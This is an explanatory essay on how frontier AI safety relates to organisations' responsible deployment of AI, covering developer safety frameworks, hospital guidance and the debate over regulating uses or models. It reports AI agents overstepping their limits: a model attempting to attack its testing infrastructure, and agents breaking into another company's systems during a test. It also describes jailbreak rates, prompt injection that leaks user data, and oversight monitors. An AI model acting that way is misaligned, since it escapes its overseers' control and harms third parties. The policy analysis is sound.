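# How frontier AI safety relates to responsible AI use in ordinary organisations

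## Frontier safety, responsible deployment and the supply chain that joins them

Frontier AI safety is the research and rules meant to keep the most capable general-purpose AI models from causing severe harm through misuse, error or acting against their instructions. Responsible deployment is the work an organisation does to make its own use of AI lawful, reliable and fair. The two jobs are mostly done by different people. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the frontier models. Hospitals, banks, schools, shops and councils use them, often through another company's product.

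### From training to the ward

Suppose a hospital buys a tool for summarising doctors' notes from a medical software company, which built it on a general-purpose model from a large AI company. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East essay on how regulation divides safety work between firms, uses such a software company as its example. Three organisations contribute to every summary. The developer trains the model, the application company turns it into a product for a particular job, and the deployer, here the hospital, uses the product in its own work.

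The developer chooses the training data, trains the model, tests its general abilities and faults, adds safeguards (measures that stop or limit harmful behaviour) and writes the documentation that customers receive. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the developer controls the original weights. The developer sees its own test results and whatever customer traffic its contracts let it keep, but not the hospital ward where staff use the model. The same model also goes to law firms, game studios and pharmacies, so the developer cannot foresee every use.

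The application company usually reaches the model through an API, a connection over which its software sends and receives text. It writes the model's standing instructions, for instance to list every medicine with its dose. It may also fine-tune the model by training it further on sample notes, which changes the weights in the company's version but not in the original. It links the product to the hospital's records and decides how to check the output against clinicians' judgement before the first sale. The result is an AI system, which consists of a model and the instructions, data, tools, permissions and people around it. The company can rewrite the instructions, add a filter or switch to a rival's model. But as Fast Company Middle East notes, it cannot easily find the weaknesses that came with the model it uses.

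The hospital decides whether to buy the tool, which wards get it, who reads a summary before anyone acts on it, and what to tell patients about the tool. It can change the tool's settings and its staff's routines, or stop using the tool. It normally can't change the tool's instructions or the model's weights. But only the hospital has the patient, the original note and the summary in one place, so it has the best chance of noticing a mistake.

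Suppose a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. A nurse who notices can correct the record and report the omission. The application company may find that its instructions never asked for allergies, or that its software cut long notes short before sending them, and it can fix either fault itself. If the model tends to drop details from long documents, the application company can add a second check or try to train the tendency out of its own version, but only the developer can correct the original model, which other companies' products also use. The fault may also be new, because developers update their models, and a tool that passed its tests in March can behave differently in June even though nobody at the hospital has changed it.

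### What frontier developers do

A missing allergy is very different from the failures that a developer's frontier safety staff work to prevent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve companies' published policies. The three dangers that recur most are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development as a whole.

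Developers first need to know whether a model can do such things. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested this in GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks for working attacks on known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, testers built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on that set, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it attacked a hardened web browser, escaped the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability it had never before assigned to a model.

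A developer must then guard against both people who misuse the model and a model that oversteps its authority. To guard against misuse, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into complying, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own training, and developers add further layers of protection to deal with such failures. Plans from 2024 on Anthropic's policy page (2026) describe four layers: access rules that vary by customer, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks.

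To test for disobedience, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security infrastructure as a tempting target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach that target in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI also checks Astra's reasoning and actions while people use it, with a monitor that can halt a task that looks unauthorised.

Safeguards such as classifiers and refusal training do little once someone steals a model's weights. The thief can run the model on private machines without the classifiers and train it to stop refusing. Securing the weights is therefore its own branch of frontier safety. Anthropic's plans include granting only temporary access, requiring approval from more than one person, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

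A frontier safety framework is the company policy that ties these measures to capability thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have specified protections in place before release, or in some cases before further training. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. The company's plan for this threshold includes classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. All twelve policies in METR's comparison contain safeguards on release, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

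OpenAI applied such a policy to Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The pause came after agents (AI systems that act through software tools) had broken into another company's systems during a test, and while early evidence suggested that Astra might cross the Critical threshold. OpenAI strengthened its protections, at first limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and released the model on 3 September with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

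It is less clear how firmly the frameworks bind anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The median was 18% and the best score, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied the strongest practice of each rival would have reached 54%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It declines to promise the recommended measures alone, arguing that if careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

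### What deployers do

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* is the clearest short account of responsible deployment for American hospitals. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published this guidance in September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and CHAI develops good practice with health systems and technology firms.

Most of the work starts before the hospital buys the tool. A hospital following the guidance asks the vendor how it tested the tool for the intended job, which biases it looked for and in which patient groups, and whether it will test the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. A tool developed on data from young, healthy people may do worse on a geriatric ward. A sensible way to trial the notes tool would be to run a few hundred old notes through it and have clinicians compare each summary with the original.

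To protect privacy, the hospital shares as little patient data as possible and uses the contract to limit what the vendor may do with it and to reserve a right to audit. Where AI directly affects care, the guidance advises telling patients when appropriate and obtaining consent where relevant. Staff need training in the specific tool and its limits, because human review does little good if the reviewer does not know what the tool tends to get wrong.

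After launch, the hospital monitors the tool. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions and periodic checks on tools that only help with paperwork. The notes tool can be hard to classify because it looks like paperwork, yet a doctor who has a few minutes and reads only the summary is making a clinical decision from it. The hospital therefore has to classify the tool by how staff use it. The hospital also needs a channel for the vendor to warn it of model updates, so that someone can repeat the tests. To be able to stop using the tool, it needs a named person with the authority to switch it off and staff who can still work from the full notes.

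In 2026 the Joint Commission turned this advice into a certification for hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certificate covers a hospital's governance and practices but, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out, not individual AI products. The guidance behind it also expressly excludes the development of AI tools, so a hospital can earn the certificate without anyone having examined the model that its notes tool runs on.

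Outside health care, organisations rely on two voluntary guides. One is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, which says it developed the framework through public comment and workshops. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern (make people responsible for AI risks), map (establish what the system is for and whom it affects), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (rank the risks and act on them). NIST is now revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

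ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it, whereas nobody certifies compliance with the NIST framework. Such guides may have more force in America than the word "voluntary" suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable as well as by what is customary, so a court could hold a company to a standard it never adopted.

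Both guides fit the notes tool better than the model beneath it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, and largely predate general-purpose models. The NIST framework starts with the system's intended use and offers profiles for particular sectors. A hospital can state the intended use of a summariser in a sentence, but a developer whose model writes poems, software and legal letters cannot, and must also consider uses it never intended.

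### Two kinds of harm

The EU AI Act builds this difference into its categories. A system is high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment, or is part of a regulated product. Systemic risks are large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Kierans and colleagues illustrate the contrast with software that evaluates job candidates. The software is high-risk because of its purpose, while the model it runs on may pose systemic risks during training, before any employer has used it.

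The harms also differ in how often they happen, which affects how anyone can learn about them. Suppose the notes tool makes a serious omission in one of every 2,000 summaries and the hospital produces 500 summaries a day. An omission would occur about every four days, so after some months of careful checking the hospital could estimate the rate fairly well and tell whether a repair had lowered it. Now suppose a developer runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of contributing to a catastrophe. It would have about a 90% chance of going a century without contributing to one, so a clean record would hardly distinguish it from a developer that ran no risk.

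Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that frontier AI can rely on the same method, since some harms could be global or irreversible. That is the main reason frontier safety relies on tests before release and thresholds fixed in advance. It also weakens developers' estimates of catastrophic risk, which rest mostly on judgement about what a test result implies and cannot be checked against events the way a hospital's error rate can.

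In practice the two kinds of harm overlap. If hundreds of hospitals use products that share one model, a fault in it can cause small local harms in all of them on the same day. METR's comparison shows that the frameworks of two developers, Cohere and NVIDIA, cover unlawful discrimination, a standard concern of deployers. Frontier concerns also appear in NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI. The reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the supplement's twelve risks, which include weapons information alongside harmful bias and invented facts.

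Safeguards against catastrophe can disrupt ordinary work. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no evident connection to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review a paused action, but a task sent through the API stops. If the notes tool ran on Astra, a false alarm in the developer's checks could leave the ward without a summary.

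Whether a model follows instructions matters more to deployers as they give it more authority. An agent that can order tests or change records can do much more damage by ignoring an instruction than a tool that only drafts text. Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by AI systems to arise first inside AI companies, and thinks it may later extend to government and other high-stakes settings.

AI companies nonetheless treat the two subjects separately in their policies. Anthropic reserves its scaling policy for catastrophic risks, by which it means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise addresses severe risks and accompanies Google's general practices for responsible AI.

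### Two communities and two questions

Specialists in these harms have different backgrounds. Responsible deployment took its methods from older fields, including risk management, privacy law, medical-device safety and the study of bias in automated decisions. International standards for general risk management and for medical devices were already in use when organisations began to write AI policies. Joint Commission and CHAI still advise hospitals to run AI oversight through their existing quality and patient-safety offices where they can.

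Frontier safety took its present institutional form in 2023. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy that year, and Anthropic published the first one in September. Eleven companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In October, just before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the British government issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a set of possible practices for what it called "a very small number of AI organisations". It noted that some practices, such as tying protections to capability thresholds, did not suit less capable systems, and it did not expect lower-risk organisations to adopt them all. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. California, New York and the EU have since based laws partly on those documents.

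NIST, the American standards agency, gives guidance both to organisations that deploy AI, such as hospitals, and to frontier developers, but in separate documents. It wrote the risk framework that deployers use, and in 2024 it launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium with about 200 industry partners. In 2026 it dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and shifted the group's focus to innovation and adoption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). But NIST also houses a centre that tests frontier models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that this centre and two national security agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing.

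Whether frontier safety and responsible deployment need separate treatment therefore involves two questions. The first is whether the developer of the model inside the notes tool should have its own legal duties, different from those of the software company and the hospital. Some people would regulate only the uses of AI, some want separate rules for frontier developers, and others want duties on every party in the chain. The second question is whether different bodies should supervise the developer and the hospital. The answer to the first doesn't settle the second, because one agency can enforce two sets of rules, and several agencies can each enforce their part of a single law.

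## The case for regulating uses and leaving models alone

Some people think AI developers need no legal duties beyond those that everyone has. They want the law to govern what a hospital, a lender or a criminal does with AI, whichever model they use. They are an unlikely alliance. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* observes that Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer with stakes in several AI start-ups, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist with a more sceptical view of AI, both objected to the same Californian bill. But they and their allies want different things from government, and some would accept exceptions for the most dangerous models.

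### Motors and blenders

California's SB 1047 would have made developers assess whether a large model could cause or enable "critical harm" before releasing it, and would have exposed them to liability. In 2024, shortly before the bill reached the governor, who vetoed it, Ng argued in TIME that it regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, another of Ng's essays, defines a technology as a tool with many possible uses, and an application as a version of it built for particular customers.

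Ng's example is the electric motor, which can drive a blender, a car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The danger depends much more on the machine than on the motor, so it makes more sense to regulate the machine. The motor's maker also can't guarantee that no customer will ever build a bomb, so a law that holds the maker liable for one requires the impossible.

Ng does want regulation. In a statement to the US Senate, Ng listed outcomes the law should secure, including safe medical devices, safe self-driving cars and loan software that does not discriminate. The TIME essay also welcomes a Senate bill against deepfake pornography and federal guidance against fake product reviews.

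The comparison works less well when the motor itself is faulty. If a batch of motors overheats, every blender containing one is dangerous, and the blender company can't repair the design. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that under American product liability law, a component's supplier can already be liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. A model that drops details from long documents, as the one in the hospital's notes tool might, looks rather like a defective component. The paper adds that fine-tuning changes the component, which makes it hard for a court to separate the developer's fault from the application company's.

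A motor's maker also loses control of the motor once it is sold, but a developer that offers its model through an API keeps running it and can cut a customer off. The comparison fits open-weight models better, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's involvement. One of Ng's main worries about SB 1047 was its effect on open models. He expected the cost of compliance to discourage their release, which would hurt competition and the academics who study them for safety flaws.

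### Punish the crime, whatever the tool

Matt Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and so stands to gain from lighter rules on building AI. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) draws on history, pointing out that no single law governs how people build computers and that the American government put no burdens on the protocols that carry internet traffic, web pages and email. The law pursues people who commit fraud by email, and it does not respond to a hammer attack by regulating how hammers are made.

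Perault also worries that rules on building models would leave customers with fewer suppliers, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated rulebook and start-ups can't. Perault mostly favours enforcing existing laws on fraud, civil rights, unfair trade practices and antitrust, and spending money to train prosecutors for cases that involve AI.

The point about start-ups depends on which developers a rule covers. The final version of SB 1047 had cost thresholds of $10 million or $100 million, depending on the kind of work, and exempted developers below them from some of its requirements. Perault's historical examples are also selective, because most are technologies whose worst accidents were survivable. Wang and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where governments control access to materials and set safety protocols for facilities in advance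 because prosecuting someone after a meltdown cannot undo it.

The difference between Perault's position and Ng's affects how burdensome regulation would be. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz have objected that rules on use reach much further than rules on models. Mowshowitz argues that a government regulating use has to check what everyone does with everything, whereas a rule on the technology falls on the laboratory and leaves everyone else free. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024), Dean Ball replies that this confuses two approaches. One is to write new rules for AI in classrooms, police departments, insurance companies and so on. The other, which Ball prefers, is to apply the ordinary law of conduct to everyone and update it where AI makes a new crime possible.

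In the demonstration Ball uses as an example, an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone camera at himself and asked GPT-4o how he was feeling. The EU AI Act bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A manager may lawfully study an employee's face, so under a law about conduct there would be no reason to ban software from doing the same.

Hammond replied in a comment under the essay that a conduct-based approach is still broader than oversight of a few laboratories, and is irrelevant to whether to have such oversight. Ball has a good answer to the fear of surveillance, since fraud law covers everyone without an inspector in every office. But Hammond is right that conduct-based regulation and laboratory oversight could coexist.

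### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and a fellow researcher, Sayash Kapoor, base their conclusion on the limited information a model has. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, discusses phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a link to a harmful web page. In their own small tests, language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the email itself is ordinary and might just mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. Because the harmful part is on a web page that the model isn't shown, a developer could prevent it from writing such emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

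They find the same difficulty in biology. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask about routine laboratory work, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. The best defences therefore tend to be at the point where an attack arrives. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of known malicious websites, which work equally well against emails that people write.

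The essay is mainly about misuse. It excludes sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and acknowledges that studying models makes sense when people rely on flawed medical or legal answers. An omission by the notes tool is closer to that last case than to phishing. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that deciding between them takes case-by-case judgement. The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest, and researchers have since tried to measure how much safety depends on the model.

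Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still leaves room for developers to work on safety, because much of that work happens outside the model, including the classifiers, account monitoring and customer-specific access described earlier. A developer that has checked that a customer is a security firm, for example, knows something the model could not work out from one request. Narayanan and Kapoor think that spotting misuse from an account's whole history is much easier than building refusals into a model. Their position differs considerably from Perault's programme, since they would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, and they think developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses.

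Some of the evidence is also out of date. In 2024 they judged that open models added little danger in the automated discovery of software flaws, compared with existing tools. GPT-6 Astra can now find such flaws itself. Their method of comparing a model with existing tools still makes sense, but the comparison needs repeating for models like GPT-6 Astra. A working attack on a web browser is also easier to recognise as dangerous than a polite email about a deadline, although security teams do write browser attacks to test their own defences.

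### Broad but shallow

Wang, Andrew Selbst, Solon Barocas and Suresh Venkatasubramanian make the argument most carefully. Barocas works at Microsoft Research and the other three work at universities. Their argument begins with older AI systems that do one job, such as scoring loan applications or screening tenants. These systems differ technically, but they all feed into decisions about people, so they raise the same worries about unfairness and unexplained refusals. A legislature can write one set of rules for all of them, and a tester can check each one against past cases with known outcomes.

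A general-purpose model isn't built for one specific job. Developers train a language model largely by having it predict missing words, and the trained model can write a bedtime story, draft a contract or produce computer code. The story might be unsuitable for children, the contract might rely on invented cases, and the code might let hackers in. Sector rules can address each of these risks. But no single goal covers all three uses, so a rule for the model itself has to ignore the details that make each one risky.

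The uses still share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Regulators use these figures as proxies for danger because they are easy to measure, but Wang and colleagues think they are usually poor proxies. A limit on computing power misses a cheap misinformation bot and may catch a harmless climate model. It also goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation.

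Companies can also design around rules that target a technology. European law on genetically modified crops targets one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead obtained commercially useful traits by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that those crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

They therefore expect model-level rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance." They doubt pre-release tests for a similar reason. A general test gives little information about how a model will behave after a customer has fine-tuned it, written instructions for it and given it to hurried staff.

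The charge of shallowness applies more to some rules than others. A threshold may be a crude way to decide which companies a law covers, but the law can still require something specific with a clear purpose, such as a test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. A general duty to build an unbiased or accurate model is a better example of what Wang and colleagues fear, because bias and accuracy mean different things in a bank and a school.

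They accept part of this and would allow rules based on technical properties under three conditions: rules on use are impractical for the risk in question; the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology; and the benefits exceed the costs. They discuss catastrophic harm, including engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI, as a case where acting only after the damage is done could be too late. They also say that developers should not be exempt from responsibility for harm further down the chain.

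Frazier and Reddie (2025) reach a similar compromise in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*. They argue that context matters more than power, comparing a large truck driven slowly by careful people with a small car driven at 90 miles an hour by inexperienced teenagers. They would still use computing power as a trigger for closer scrutiny. They also argue that training data shapes a model in ways that later adjustment can't fully correct, so a model trained on records from North American hospitals may do badly in a rural African clinic. Because context matters in this way, they want developers to disclose more about their data, through an industry scheme or a public body.

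### Harms without a deployer

A rule on AI in hiring or lending applies only when someone uses a model for those purposes. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in 2026, no hospital or bank was using them, so rules on medical or banking uses would not have applied. A thief who steals a model's weights would also ignore rules on use. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many otherwise well-thought-out proposals for regulating advanced AI ignore the technical and strategic realities of building it safely.

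Supporters of use-based rules could argue that general law still applies, and that a company whose systems an agent damages can sue. That is reasonable for a break-in with an identifiable victim and a solvent developer, but it does little about a pandemic. They could also argue that a developer running an agent in a test is using it, so a rule on that use could apply. This seems partly right, but if only a few companies run such tests on unreleased frontier models, the rule would in effect be a rule for frontier developers.

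Wang and colleagues answer instead by looking at each step an attacker must take. To make a biological weapon, someone has to turn an idea into genetic data, make a living organism from it, grow and test the organism, and then release it. AI may help most with the early steps. The later ones still need materials, equipment and time, so governments can screen sales of biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories. Those controls work whichever model the attacker uses, including a stolen one. They could become less effective, since an attacker might use a model to find ingredients that nobody screens or to speed up the slow steps. The approach also works poorly against cyberattacks, which may require only software and a connection.

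### Resilience instead of restraint

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing for more than rules on use. With Rishi Bommasani, they announced a non-profit research organisation and set out its position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and think that slower change will set the pace of AI's effects on society.

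None of this reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier view. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word never implied a small effect.

The new essay argues against two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues include in it many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share the prediction and so focus on slowing AI down. The second group treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and tries to limit the adoption of AI. The essay criticises, for example, resistance to self-driving cars, which it says are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

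Those bans are rules on use, so the authors object to some rules on applications as well as some on models. They therefore don't simply belong to a camp that wants fewer rules on models and more on applications.

In medicine, for example, clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether testing could become faster, perhaps partly through computer simulation, and how the regulator would have to change. An enthusiast may overlook the trials, and a defender of the present system may mention them without considering how to shorten them.

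Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, with model alignment as only one of them. They consider resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Perault thinks existing laws are mostly enough if the state can enforce them, while Kapoor and colleagues think institutions need serious reform, which could well mean more public spending and more government capacity. The weakness of their position is that if institutions change as slowly as they say, the defences may arrive after the models that make them necessary.

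### Colorado's law on decisions about people

Colorado has struggled to turn the use-based view into law. Governor Jared Polis signed a broad AI act in May 2024 after asking the legislature to revisit it. Its main requirements were a duty of care, a risk management programme and impact assessments, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). In 2025 lawmakers postponed the act to 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and the legislature replaced it in May, before it took effect.

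The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and has a real influence on a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services. Ranking or scoring people counts as influence if it affects the outcome, but clerical help does not. The law applies regardless of the size of the underlying model.

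| Who | Main duties under Colorado's act |
| --- | --- |
| Developer of a covered tool | Describe its intended uses, known harmful uses, limits and types of training data; explain how to monitor it and review its output; tell deployers about important updates; keep records for three years |
| Deployer, such as an employer or lender | Tell people about the tool before using it; explain an adverse outcome within 30 days; let people correct wrong data and ask for human review; keep records for three years |

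"Developer" here means whoever supplies the decision tool, which may be an application company. A general chatbot falls outside the act if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them. The maker of a frontier model can therefore often avoid all these duties, as it should under the use-based view.

For example, a garden centre in Denver with twelve staff might use a recruitment tool that scores applicants. The act has no exemption for small employers. The garden centre can meet the first duty with a prominent notice near its application form. If the score contributes to a rejection, the garden centre has 30 days to send the applicant a plain account of the decision and the tool's part in it, with instructions for getting more information and challenging the result. That information includes the tool's name, version and developer, and the kinds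 of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied these details.

If the applicant asks for human review, someone with the authority and training to change the decision must look at the original evidence and not simply defer to the score. In a business this small, that person may well be the owner. The act requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the possible harm to the person, the cost of review and whether qualified staff are available. A small employer may have a good case for refusing, but it must support its refusal with specific evidence.

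An owner who asks an ordinary chatbot to rank job applications may be in a worse position. The exclusion for chatbots probably does not apply, because the owner intends to use the chatbot for a hiring decision. But the developer never sold it for that purpose and owes the owner none of the documents.

The hospital's notes tool is mostly exempt because the act excludes most health care organisations that fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. These organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. The same hospital would have to comply with the act if it used AI to choose nurses. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law also considers state and local governments exempt, even though public benefits are on the list of covered decisions.

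The department adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026, about six weeks before the start date. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, had asked for a delay of at least a year and complained that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two other groups in asking for stronger rules.

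Enforcement may start later than the act's duties. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has challenged the act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the act, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after a ruling on that request. A federal law could also override the act.

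Colorado's enforcement arrangements lend some support to the objection that a government can't watch every user. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and businesses normally get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. For the 2026–27 budget year the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 of an extra employee, which is too little to inspect the state's employers, lenders and landlords.

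The usual reply is that consumer law has always relied on complaints rather than on inspecting everyone, and rejected applicants learn from Colorado's notices that they have something to complain about. People can also still sue under existing discrimination law, where a court divides the fault between developer and deployer. The act cancels most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so each still has some reason to take care.

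But an employer that ignores the act will not send the notices, and its rejected applicants may never learn that software scored them. The attorney general would need another way to find such employers. The best place to start is probably the company that sold them the scoring tool, because it has a list of its customers.

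## The case for separate rules on frontier developers

Colorado's law relies largely on complaints from people already harmed by a decision. Supporters of separate rules for frontier developers want the few companies that train the most capable models to have duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

### Three problems with powerful models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to set out the argument in full. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They define frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because they want some precautions to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

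The first problem is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes improved suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Abilities also grow after release. For example, users discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and a model with a search engine or a calculator can do more than it can alone.

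Released models are also hard to control. Users keep finding jailbreaks, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send the user's private data to the attacker. A developer will also struggle to prepare safeguards for capabilities it does not know its model has.

The third problem is that models spread. Training a frontier model costs far more than running it, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMa model. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

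These problems explain why supporters doubt that a hospital or a bank could prevent the worst harms. Suppose the model inside the hospital's notes tool could also help someone design a pathogen. The hospital tests the tool on old patient notes, so it would not find out. Even if it did, cancelling its contract would not stop an attacker, who would use the developer's chatbot or a stolen copy of the model rather than the hospital's tool. The hospital could obey every rule on medical AI without reducing this danger.

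That is a good argument against relying on deployers, but a weaker argument that developers can do the job, since developers may also miss the ability in their tests, and nobody can recall weights that are already on the internet. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to assess risks before release, bring in outside experts and protect the weights from theft. They also want companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is one of the defences Wang and colleagues favour.

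The paper lists enforcement options ranging from voluntary certification and fines to requiring a government licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to train one. Its authors would reserve licences for the highest risks and thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023. Other people doubt that any conditions would make it safe to develop the most advanced AI, and want governments to ban its development.

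The scheme assumes that frontier models will continue to need resources that few organisations have. The paper concedes that if millions of people could make one, governments might do better to regulate use and build defences.

### Computing power, ability or company

A law on frontier developers needs a test that decides which models or companies it covers. The usual test is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Toner and Fist, who held workshops on the question in 2023, found several advantages to this approach. For a given type of model, more compute generally means more ability. Companies can also measure compute fairly easily, and because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold leaves small developers out.

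Wang and colleagues' objection that compute is a poor proxy for danger still applies. Toner and Fist add that companies would look for creative ways to count compute to stay under a threshold. Similarly, American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many people split large payments into smaller ones to avoid being reported.

Capability thresholds work better for setting which protections a covered company needs, as they do in developers' own frameworks, than for determining whether a law applies at all. A law that applied to any model that tests show could help people make biological weapons, for example, would target the danger more directly. But someone would have to run the tests to find out whether the law applied, and a developer that wanted to avoid the law would have a reason not to run them.

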